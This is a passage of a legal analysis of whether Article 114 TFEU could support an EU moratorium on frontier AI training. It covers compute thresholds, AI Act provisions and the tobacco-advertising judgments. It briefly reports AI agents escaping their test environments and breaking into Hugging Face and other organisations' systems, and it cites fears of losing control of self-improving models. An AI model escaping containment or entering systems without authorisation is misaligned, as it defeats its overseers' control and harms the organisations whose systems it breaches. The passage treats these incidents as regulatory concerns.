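# Could Article 114 TFEU support an EU-wide moratorium on frontier AI training?

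## What a training moratorium would be, and what Article 114 requires

A moratorium on frontier AI training would be a law that temporarily forbids developers to train AI models above some level of capability or computing power. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the European Union replace differing national rules with common ones for the sake of its internal market. The EU relied mainly on that article for the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Whether the same article could support a moratorium had little practical importance until the autumn of 2026.

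In her yearly address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen backed a slowdown in self-improving AI. She said the heads of the most advanced AI companies were telling the EU that it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning models that help to build their own successors. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, she argued that coming models will make hacking possible on a new scale and that AI agents have already escaped the environments built to contain them. She promised to invite the leading laboratories to talks and to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on testing advanced models, but she set no date for the talks and announced no binding limit.

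The Reuters report in Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) described this as support for a pause, but the words it quoted did not go that far. Her phrase "pace the frontier" echoed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who opposes a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

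No proposal for a binding EU moratorium had surfaced by early December 2026, nor had any report that the talks with the laboratories had taken place. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that members called for international agreements and argued over domestic safeguards in a debate on 22 October, but it mentions no call for an EU training ban. National leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November and agreed to return to it on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. By 30 November, von der Leyen was saying that Europe may be behind in building frontier models, "and we need to speed up here", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. She pointed to seven planned "gigafactories", large computing sites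 where companies could train advanced models inside Europe.

Others want a binding stop. WeMove Europe's August petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), urges the EU to halt the development of systems that show dangerous capabilities and to lead work towards a temporary pause. More than 70 British parliamentarians asked their government to support a bill against superintelligence, but the government declined (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have their own bill.

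Nobody seems to have published an analysis of whether Article 114 could support a training moratorium. The closest work, *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025), examines how the article is already used. It argues that with the AI Act the EU moved from easing trade to building a "common regulated market", with the protection of fundamental rights among its aims. That may describe the trend fairly, but it does not settle whether a ban on making something would count as a market rule. The answer has to come from judgments on other subjects (cigarettes, chemicals, short selling), where the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided how far the article reaches.

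### What a law would count

An AI model of the relevant kind is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text, images or code cut into small pieces called tokens, has it predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters after each error to make later predictions slightly better. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. That level rises every few months, which makes the definition awkward for a statute. Proposals to limit training therefore usually use a measure that engineers can count, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are the basic arithmetic operations that chips carry out during training.

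The standard approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out the corrections. "Active" is there because many models use only some of their parameters on any one token. Take a model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

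If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for about 35 days, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just over 10²⁵, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under stricter duties. Training on this scale takes place in particular buildings over several weeks, so a legislator can forbid it at those sites.

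A training threshold (the amount of computation above which a rule applies) is still crude. A developer can avoid it by stopping just below it or, unless the law rules this out, by starting from an existing model and claiming that only the additional computation counts. As methods improve, developers also need less computation to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models it would once have covered. A moratorium aimed only at the frontier would probably start above 10²⁵ floating-point operations and would need a procedure for raising or lowering that figure.

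### Four designs

"Moratorium" can refer to quite different laws, and the differences matter more under Article 114 than they might elsewhere because the article concerns the EU's internal market. Four designs cover most of the possibilities.

- A **sales ban** forbids placing on the EU market (first making available there) any model trained above the threshold after a set date.
- A **combined ban** adds to this a prohibition on such training inside the EU.
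- A **training-only ban** prohibits the training inside the EU and has no rule on selling models.
- A **stop power** forbids nothing in advance. An EU body may suspend particular training runs, or a class of them, for limited periods on evidence of risk.

Two hypothetical companies, Aubrac and Redmesa, are each about to train the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model above, and the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Aubrac trains in a data centre near Lyon. Redmesa trains in Texas and sells access to its models across the EU.

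| Design | Aubrac, training in France | Redmesa, training in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Sales ban | May train the model and sell it outside the EU, but not inside | The same |
| Combined ban | May neither train in the EU nor sell there | May train in Texas and sell outside the EU, but not inside |
| Training-only ban | Must drop the run or move it abroad; may sell the result in the EU | Carries on as before |
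| Stop power | Must halt when the EU body orders it to | Carries on, unless the law makes EU sales depend on obeying the order |

The sales ban is the most familiar kind of law here, since legislators often keep products off the market. It would discourage training only by removing the revenue a developer could expect from European customers, and data centres could keep running. It also has a gap close to the danger von der Leyen described. Depending on how the law defined "placing on the market", Aubrac might train its model, sell it to nobody, and use it internally to help design the next one.

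A training-only ban is in one sense the purest moratorium, but it has the oddest result. Aubrac would have to stop its training run near Lyon, while Redmesa, which trains outside the EU, could still sell an equivalent model in Paris. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that sceptics of von der Leyen's plan had noted that most of the leading developers are outside Europe. This is a real objection to a training-only ban, which would reach few of the training runs that people worry about. It is a much weaker objection to a sales ban, which would apply equally to Redmesa and Aubrac. The planned gigafactories would somewhat weaken the objection to a training-only ban by bringing more training within reach of EU law.

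A stop power comes closest to what several people have suggested. In *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Tekla Emborg urged policymakers to work out an emergency brake on developing or deploying highly capable AI, in case one is needed. According to Common Dreams, Amodei's outline for legislation of 30 November 2026 includes a government power to block models that prove unsafe in testing and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Neither author tied the idea to Article 114. The hard question for the EU is whether that article lets the legislature give such a power to a European body at all.

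### Conferral, and why the choice of article matters

A national parliament could normally pass any of these laws, subject to its constitution, but the EU has only the powers its member states have given it in the treaties. This is the principle of conferral, set out in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. No treaty article gives the EU a general power over artificial intelligence or dangerous technologies. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly*, an article on the EU's financial-technology laws, describes the same gap in a related field. It treats the treaties as lacking a digital competence, and Article 114 as the default that legislators use in its absence.

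Every EU law must have a legal basis, the treaty article that gives the EU power to adopt it and sets the procedure. If no article gives the EU that power, the law is void. A law can also be annulled if the EU had the power to adopt it but used the wrong article, because different articles give different institutions a say. In 1987 the Court annulled two regulations on tariff preferences for developing countries because the Council, where the governments of the member states vote, had not named its legal basis and had relied partly on an article that required unanimity. The article on trade policy, which allowed majority voting, was enough.

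The Court judges the choice of legal basis on objective factors, chiefly the law's aim and content. Even many references to the internal market in the preamble are not enough if the law's provisions do something else. A moratorium looks vulnerable on this test because von der Leyen's two grounds, hacking and loss of control, concern security and safety and have little to do with trade between member states.

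### The text of Article 114

Article 114 is in Part Three of the TFEU, *Union Policies and Internal Actions*, in a chapter on the approximation of laws. Approximation, or harmonisation, means replacing differing national rules with common ones. Six of the article's ten paragraphs matter most here.

Article 114(1) allows Parliament and the Council to adopt measures to approximate national laws, regulations and administrative practices "which have as their object the establishment and functioning of the internal market". The internal market is an area without internal frontiers in which goods, persons, services and capital move freely. Article 114 applies "save where otherwise provided in the Treaties", so the EU must use a more specific article if one covers the measure. The word "measures" leaves the form open, so a moratorium could be a regulation, which binds companies directly, or a directive,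 which member states write into their own law.

A moratorium would be difficult to base on Article 114 because there may be no differing national laws to approximate. There would be if, for example, France banned large training runs and Germany allowed them, but no member state is known to have such a ban. The Court lets the EU act ahead of national laws in some circumstances, but its genuine-object test requires that the measure genuinely aim to remove likely obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition.

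Article 114(2) excludes tax, the free movement of persons, and the rights and interests of employees from the article's scope. Because tax is excluded, the EU could not use Article 114 to impose a moratorium through a levy on computing power set so high that nobody would train a frontier model.

Article 114(3) requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it makes proposals on health, safety, environmental or consumer protection, and to take account of new scientific facts. Parliament and the Council must also seek a high level of protection. An Article 114 law can therefore be strict for safety reasons. But paragraph 3 only governs how the EU uses its power under paragraph 1, and does not create a separate power to protect people from dangerous things.

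**Paragraphs 4 and 5** cover member states that want to depart from the common rule. A state may keep an existing national law to meet "major needs", which include public security and the protection of life and health, or to protect the environment or the working environment. The conditions for introducing a new law are much stricter. The state must have new scientific evidence concerning the environment or the working environment, and the law must address a problem specific to that state that arose after the EU acted. In both cases the state must notify the Commission, which approves or rejects the law.

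Suppose the EU adopted a moratorium with a high threshold and Denmark later wanted a lower one. A Danish law already in force might survive, but a new one almost certainly would not, because the risk of losing control of an AI model is not specific to Denmark and is not, on any ordinary reading, an environmental or workplace matter. Once EU law has settled a matter, member states may no longer legislate on it, which lawyers call pre-emption. A weak EU moratorium could therefore leave a cautious country with less freedom to act than it has now.

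Paragraph 10 softens this a little by requiring harmonising laws, in appropriate cases, to include a safeguard clause. The clause lets member states take provisional measures for non-economic reasons, subject to EU control (treaty extract published by KAN). A sales rule with such a clause might let Denmark temporarily suspend one alarming model even if it complied with EU law.

### Who votes and who can sue

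Article 114 uses the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a law, the Economic and Social Committee (an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups) gives an opinion, and Parliament and the Council must agree on one text. Parliament acts by majority. In the Council, a law needs the votes of at least 55% of the member states (currently 15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so France and Germany, which together have roughly a third of the population, could not block a moratorium without other states.

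Much of Article 114's appeal is that it allows majority voting. Article 115 also allows harmonisation for the internal market, but it requires every government to agree, permits only directives, and gives Parliament only a right to be consulted. Article 352, the treaty's reserve power, also requires unanimity. Under either article, a single government hoping to host a gigafactory could block a training ban. Under Article 114, other governments could outvote it, but it would then have a strong reason to challenge the ban in court.

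A member state has two months from an EU law's publication to ask the Court of Justice to annul it under Article 263 TFEU, and it need not show that the law harms it. Parliament, the Council and the Commission have the same right. Lack of competence is one of the grounds for annulment. If the Court agrees, it declares the law void, though it may preserve some of the law's effects.

Companies have a harder time challenging EU legislation directly. Aubrac would have to show that the law concerned it "individually", meaning that the law singled it out much as a letter addressed to it would. The Court reads this strictly. Even if Aubrac were the only company in Europe training above the threshold, others could later do the same, so its action would very probably fail. Its realistic option is to challenge a French measure that applies the ban in a French court, and argue that the EU law behind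 the measure is invalid. The French court would then refer the question to the Court of Justice, which alone can strike down an EU law. Redmesa, though American, could do the same if an authority kept its model off the market.

The stop power differs on this point because an order to suspend a training run near Lyon would be a decision addressed to Aubrac. Aubrac could challenge the order directly before the General Court, the EU's lower court, and argue in the same action that Article 114 did not allow the EU to create the stop power.

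None of these actions suspends the law automatically. A claimant has to ask for interim relief and show both urgency and an arguable case. Judgments usually take more than a year, so a twelve-month moratorium on a doubtful legal basis might well expire before the Court ruled on it.

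## The AI Act: what Article 114 already carries

The EU already regulates frontier models under Article 114, through the AI Act. Anyone defending a moratorium would start there, because the Act contains outright prohibitions, a training-compute threshold measured in floating-point operations and a power to take a model off the market. But its prohibitions apply to selling and using AI, whereas a moratorium would ban training frontier models. No court appears to have ruled on whether Article 114 was the right legal basis for the Act, and the Court of Justice does not treat the legislature's past practice as a precedent on such questions. The Act therefore mainly shows what the EU institutions believed they could do.

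Member states had until the autumn of 2024 to bring a direct action against the Act, and until October 2026 to challenge the amendments that took effect in July. A company can still attack the legal basis indirectly, for example when it contests a fine.

### Why the Act rests on Article 114

The Act's preamble gives the usual reasons for relying on Article 114. According to its third recital (recitals are the numbered paragraphs that give reasons for an EU law), certain member states had "already explored" national AI rules, and differing rules could fragment the internal market and leave companies less certain of the law. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* points out that this wording fits a claim that obstacles to trade were likely to appear, but not that national laws were already distorting competition. In a 2015 judgment on seal products, the Court accepted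 that a preamble need only describe the general situation, without naming the states whose laws cause the problem. But a moratorium could not simply reuse the recital, because the national rules it mentions were about making AI trustworthy and safe, and no member state appears to have explored a ban on large training runs.

A few rules have a second legal basis, Article 16 TFEU, which lets the EU protect personal data. They restrict how law-enforcement bodies use remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces), biometric categorisation and AI assessments of individuals.

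In September 2022 the Council Legal Service, which advises the governments in the Council, considered whether the law also needed Article 87(2), on police cooperation, because police forces would use some of the systems it covered. Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"* quotes the opinion at length. The lawyers distinguished the proposal's main aim from its incidental effects. They regarded the proposal as a "product safety framework" that set conditions for entering the market, with certification and CE marking (the mark showing that a product meets EU rules) for high-risk systems. Public security was not among its stated aims. The lawyers rejected Article 87 because they considered the law's indirect effects on police forces irrelevant to the choice of legal basis. They kept Article 16 because the biometric restrictions directly pursued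 data protection, and that aim was inseparable from the market aim.

Under this reasoning, a law whose main aim is the market may slow AI research a good deal without needing a different legal basis, because the slowdown is only an effect. That helps the case for a moratorium, but the lawyers relied on the absence of a public-security aim, and a moratorium would almost have to state one. It would also lack the procedure for admitting compliant products to the market that made the 2022 proposal look like market law.

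The opinion was advisory, and it concerned a text without the present rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which negotiators added in 2023. Those rules made security much more central to the Act. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its effects on public security, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. So the legislature has already used Article 114 against the two dangers von der Leyen named. It also tied the definition of systemic risk to a significant impact on the EU market, and left companies free to sell the models if they manage the risks.

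Scholars have argued more about fundamental rights than about security, but the dispute has the same structure. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* finds Article 114 a strong basis for the Act insofar as the Act prevents a patchwork of national rules, and a weaker one insofar as protecting rights becomes the core of the law. The Act's third recital supports the first reading, while the sixth puts the EU's values and fundamental rights at the centre. The paper quotes Almada and Petit, who describe the Act as a product-safety instrument expressed largely in the language of fundamental rights. It ultimately defends the Act as part of the move to a "common regulated market".

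That defence depends on the Act's rights provisions accompanying a large body of ordinary product rules. A free-standing moratorium would have no such rules to accompany, which is a reason to write it as an amendment to the Act. The Court has accepted this technique for bans on other products.

The EU recently amended the Act in this way. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, mainly postpones duties for high-risk systems, but it also prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Its text, in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), cites Article 114 alone. It justifies the new prohibitions on grounds of dignity, safety, the protection of women and children, and clarity for companies about their duties.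 It does not argue that national bans on such systems were dividing the market. Supporters of a moratorium could fairly point to this, but opponents would answer that the new bans are small additions to a list that the Act already requires the Commission to keep under review.

### The provisions closest to a moratorium

The Act's prohibitions, in Article 5, cover social scoring, seriously harmful manipulation, and systems that build facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, among other things. The article generally forbids placing such a system on the market, putting it into service (supplying it for first use, or using it oneself), and using it. For live facial recognition by police in public places, it forbids only the use, with exceptions. It does not forbid anyone to develop a system.

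Under a recital to the 2026 amendments, the new bans "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images and similar material. For providers, the companies that develop AI and put it on the market, the ban covers only placing on the market and putting into service. The legislature thus left development alone even for child sexual abuse material. It had practical reasons, since a developer cannot always separate a forbidden capability from a harmless one, and another recital protects testing that checks whether a system complies. The legislature may therefore have chosen this limit without Article 114 requiring it. It also defended the bans as "closely tailored" interferences with the freedom to conduct a business, which would be harder to argue for a ban on every model above a numerical threshold.

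Article 51 of the AI Act already sets such a threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, though the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can update the figure as it ages through a delegated act, which changes a law without a full legislative procedure unless Parliament or the Council objects. A moratorium might not be able to use the same method, because the treaty allows delegation only for the non-essential parts of a law. The figure would then decide what is forbidden, rather than who has extra duties, and a court might well consider that essential.

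Article 52 binds a provider earlier than any other provision. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Aubrac, the hypothetical company near Lyon, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on about the 29th day of its 35-day run. But it has to reserve its chips and choose its model size and data well in advance, so it will know the total before it starts. If it plans to sell the model in the EU, the two weeks could begin, and even end, before training starts. An EU body deciding whether to halt a run would need this information.

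Article 55 then requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make it misbehave), to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use. The word "development" is the most useful in the Act for arguing that Article 114 reaches training.

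The power closest to a moratorium is in Article 93. The Commission may request a provider to restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may also request "mitigation measures" where its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. These requests are effectively binding, because a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the market. One could argue that mitigation measures might include pausing further training of a model already on the market, and nothing in the wording clearly rules that out. But that would be a bold reading, and it would not cover a new model that nobody outside the company has seen.

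The Act also requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, criticises this duty for leaving open who may stop a system and on what evidence. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. However, the duty applies to systems in operation, such as recruitment tools or medical devices, and the 2026 amendments postponed it to December 2027 at the earliest.

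### What the Commission has done with its powers

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. A case for it to consider had already arisen in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw during a test of hacking skills and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public.

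The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the first set went to about ten companies and the second to about twenty, and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*.

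By mid-October the press was describing an investigation, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked directly to the hacking by AI agents. The letters to the two companies cover the same subjects as the August requests, so they may be the same letters or a follow-up. Hardwareluxx noted that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, and that nobody had disclosed whether it had sent simple requests or formal decisions. A request for information is the first step. The Commission may then evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and it could demand risk-reducing measures under Article 93 only after that evaluation. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any model.

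The episode has already led to a dispute over the Act's scope, with legal experts arguing that it covers only models on the market and so does not reach accidents in pre-release testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require a report of the next one.

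The official argued for a wide reading but still left the testing phase outside it. Virkkunen's remedy also concerns the market. In remarks quoted by cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but she did not suggest that the company should never have trained it.

### Where the Act stops

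The experts' argument rests on Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act research, testing and development of AI systems or models before they reach the market or go into service. The only exception to this exclusion is testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

The preamble justifies the research exclusion by the need to support innovation and respect scientific freedom, and does not suggest that the EU lacked the power to go further. So although both exclusions appear to obstruct a training ban, since training is a form of development, a later legislature could weigh those interests differently and repeal them. It would then need to show for the first time that Article 114 covers the excluded activities, and the EU's separate and limited powers over research would make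 that harder.

The gap matters most for models that a company uses but never sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, and that models which help build their successors often do so inside the company. She argues that such models may still fall under the Act. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines four readings of the Act's scope that would cover them, then the objections, the most complicated of which is the research exclusion. If Redmesa opened an office in Dublin and used an unreleased model there only to design the next one, its lawyer would call that scientific research and development. The Commission could reply that it is ordinary commercial work done for revenue.

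Recital 97 of the preamble helps the Commission somewhat, because it states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and every model a moratorium would target is presumed to carry that risk. The law firm Weil reads the same recital as leaving purely internal use outside the Act if the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights. How far the recital helps is doubtful, because it cannot override the articles. The Commission's own guidance, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, lists some internal use among its examples of placing a model on the market. The Act may therefore cover more than the companies would like, though no court has decided where its limits lie.

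Article 2(3) excludes uses that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes from the Act, and leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. Here the legislature was mostly following the treaties. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and a moratorium under Article 114 would have to respect that too. The French defence ministry could probably train a model above the threshold while the law stopped Aubrac from doing so at the next site. The exclusion is limited, because a model that also has civilian customers stays within the Act, and the text refers to AI systems without mentioning general-purpose models. But a government that wanted to escape a moratorium would have an obvious national-security argument, which would sound stronger the more the EU justified the moratorium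 on security grounds.

### Does the Act regulate training, or preparation for sale?

Some of the Act's duties affect what happens during training. A provider must document how it trained the model, keep a policy for complying with copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of high-risk systems must meet quality standards for their training data. The Commission goes further and treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which it learns from most of its data. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the duties therefore apply from that point through all later development and use. Together with the notification duty in Article 52 and the word "development" in Article 55, this makes a reasonable case that Article 114 already supports regulation of training itself.

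The AI Act's duties on training are a weaker precedent for a moratorium than they seem, because they fall on a "provider", and a developer becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes development before that point, but the duties can still begin at the pre-training run because a company cannot reconstruct its training records afterwards. If it intends to sell in the EU, it has to comply from the start.

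On the ordinary reading, the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the EU market, not when it trains one. If Aubrac trained its model near Lyon and then deleted it, it would not need a copyright policy or a summary of its training data. The rules would also not apply if Aubrac sold the model only in Brazil, even though the training took place in France with the same chips and the same dangers. Redmesa trained its model in Texas but sells it in Paris, so it has all the duties. According to the preamble, its copyright policy must meet EU standards wherever the training took place.

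This helps the case for a sales ban. Such a ban would keep any model trained above the threshold after a certain date off the EU market. It would make a fact about training a condition of sale, as the Act already does with copyright and data quality. The Act offers very little support for a training-only ban, because that ban would apply whether or not anyone meant to sell the model. A combined ban falls in between. Its prohibition on training would look most like the existing duties if it covered only training for the EU market, but then it would not cover the model that Aubrac keeps for itself.

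The closest thing to a rule on whether training may continue is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, undertake to go on developing a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. The 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and remove the Commission's power to approve a code by a binding act. The code does not settle whether a legislature could use Article 114 to turn this undertaking into law.

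### Could a member state ban training itself?

If the EU does nothing, Denmark or France might want to act alone. A national ban on selling models that comply with the AI Act would almost certainly fail, because the Act has settled the conditions for entering the market. It is less clear whether a national ban on training would fail.

The first recital counts heavily against it. It describes the Act as preventing member states from imposing "restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act explicitly authorises them. A few articles authorise national laws, such as those that protect workers better or further limit biometric identification, but none mentions training. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that displacing national rules is probably the Act's main effect. On its account, the Act occupies almost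 the whole field of AI systems policy but imposes substantive duties in only a small part of it. A system for which the Act prescribes nothing is then also free of national rules, because the EU has in effect decided that it should be.

If this applied to training, the EU would, oddly, have excluded development from its own law in Article 2(8) while forbidding member states to regulate it. A court could reach that result, but it probably would not. Pre-emption normally follows from what a law regulates, and Article 2(8) puts pre-market development outside the Act. The restriction appears in a recital, and the articles contain no separate free-movement clause (a provision forbidding member states to block compliant products) to support it. The recital also mentions only AI systems, while the Act treats general-purpose models separately, as components that companies use to build systems. The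 analysis in *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* also concerns systems.

Denmark would still have to comply with other EU law. A training ban would restrict the freedom of companies from other member states to set up and offer services in Denmark, so the government would have to justify it, most likely on grounds of public security, and show that it was proportionate. The government might rely on the national-security exclusion, but the Court has held that a state does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A 2015 EU directive also requires states to notify the Commission of certain technical rules before adopting them, including bans on manufacturing a product. National courts must refuse to apply a rule that a state should have notified but did not. It is uncertain whether a trained model is a "product" for this purpose, so a cautious government would notify.

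The answer also affects whether the EU itself can use Article 114. If the Act already bars national training bans, the EU can hardly claim that it must legislate to prevent member states from adopting conflicting ones. If the Act leaves member states free to adopt bans, conflicts become possible and Article 114 looks easier to use. But a Danish training ban would not stop a model trained in France from being sold in Denmark, so the EU would have to argue that the ban appreciably distorted competition by putting Danish developers at a disadvantage.

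## The tobacco advertising judgments: where Article 114 stops

Most of the tests a moratorium would have to pass come from a dispute over tobacco advertising. In October 2000 the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on nearly all tobacco advertising, the first time it had annulled a harmonising law because the legislature had exceeded its power to harmonise. Germany, which brought the case, argued that the ban was really a health law. A government outvoted on a training moratorium would probably argue that the moratorium was really a security law.

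### The 1998 directive and Germany's challenge

In July 1998 Parliament and the Council adopted Directive 98/43, which prohibited all forms of tobacco advertising and sponsorship in the European Community. An earlier directive already covered television. According to the *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the new directive also prohibited free distribution meant to promote tobacco and restricted the use of cigarette brand names on other goods. It allowed little beyond messages within the tobacco trade, advertising where tobacco was on sale, and foreign publications not mainly intended for the Community market. Article 5 of the directive let member states adopt stricter rules to protect health.

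The legislature relied on Article 100a of the EC Treaty, the predecessor of Article 114, together with two articles on the freedom to set up businesses and provide services. The Court applied the same reasoning to all three.

The voting rules help explain why nobody had won such a case earlier. Stephen Weatherill, in *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising*, points out that until 1987 harmonising laws needed every government's agreement, so no government had been outvoted and left with a reason to sue. Once a majority could adopt such laws, an outvoted government could challenge them before the Court, as Germany did in October 1998.

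Germany could argue that the legislature had used the market article to get round a prohibition, because the treaty expressly excluded harmonising national laws to protect human health, as Article 168(5) TFEU still does. Opponents of a moratorium would lack that argument, since the treaties contain no such exclusion for AI. The closest thing is the clause that reserves national security to the member states.

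Germany argued that tobacco advertising hardly crossed borders, so differing national rules obstructed very little trade. Posters, cinema advertisements, ashtrays and parasols stayed in one country. Newspapers and magazines did cross borders, but well under 5% of magazines went to other member states, and countries that banned tobacco advertisements in their own press still let foreign papers in. Belgian and Irish law expressly allowed this, and attempts in the French courts to stop such imports had failed. Germany added that the only advertising the law still permitted, at the point of sale, made up 2% of the industry's advertising spending. It argued that a law abolishing almost all tobacco advertising could hardly be meant to ease trade in it.

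Parliament, the Council and the Commission replied that the article allowed them to regulate a market as well as open it up. They listed earlier laws that did so, including total bans on certain dangerous substances and the common dates for summer time. They argued that advertising agencies designed campaigns centrally but could not offer one design everywhere because national rules differed. They also thought it was enough that national laws might diverge further.

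The Commission argued that health had been the main aim of the national advertising laws, perhaps the only one, but became secondary once the Community harmonised them. Defenders of a moratorium could make the same argument only if there were national training laws to harmonise. Without such laws, security would be an aim of the EU law itself.

### What the Court required of a market law

In its own analysis, which starts at paragraph 76, the Court accepted that health policy had inspired most of the national rules and that a market law may affect health. But the legislature could not use another article to get round the Treaty's ban on harmonising health laws, so the outcome depended on whether the directive was really a market law.

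In paragraph 83 the Court rejected the institutions' widest claim, holding that Article 100a did not confer "a general power to regulate the internal market" because the Community had only the powers the treaty gave it. A measure had to improve the conditions for the market's establishment and functioning. Showing that companies sell frontier models across Europe and that the models need rules would therefore not be enough to support a moratorium.

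Under the genuine-object test in paragraph 84, a measure must "genuinely have as its object" the improvement of those market conditions. A mere difference between national rules or an abstract risk to trade is not enough. The Court reasoned that if it were, no court could ever find that the legislature had gone too far, because national laws differ on nearly everything and someone can always imagine a trade problem that a difference might cause. The Court therefore checks whether the law in fact pursues the aims the legislature stated (paragraph 85).

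Paragraph 86 covers cases where national laws have not yet diverged, as might well be true for a moratorium. The legislature may act early, but the future obstacles must be likely and the law must be designed to prevent them. Even if the EU proved that national training bans were coming, it could still fail the second condition if its own ban did nothing for the trade that those bans would obstruct.

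Paragraph 88 helps supporters of a moratorium because it allows public health to be "a decisive factor" in what a law contains, once the law meets the market conditions. The Court relied partly on the treaty's requirement of a high level of health protection. Article 114(3) sets the same requirement for safety, so the reasoning should extend to the danger of losing control of an AI model. Safety can therefore determine how strict a market law is, but it cannot replace the market aim that Article 114 requires.

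### Newspapers, posters and parasols

The Court then considered each kind of advertising. It accepted Germany's evidence that newspapers and magazines faced no import obstacles. But national laws were becoming steadily stricter, so future obstacles were probable, and the legislature could have banned tobacco advertisements in the press alone.

An imaginary magazine printed in Luxembourg with tobacco advertisements illustrates the logic. If Belgium bans such advertisements and starts to enforce the ban against imports, the magazine can no longer enter Belgium. If every member state bans them, the publisher drops the advertisements, so the ban allows the magazine to move freely between states.

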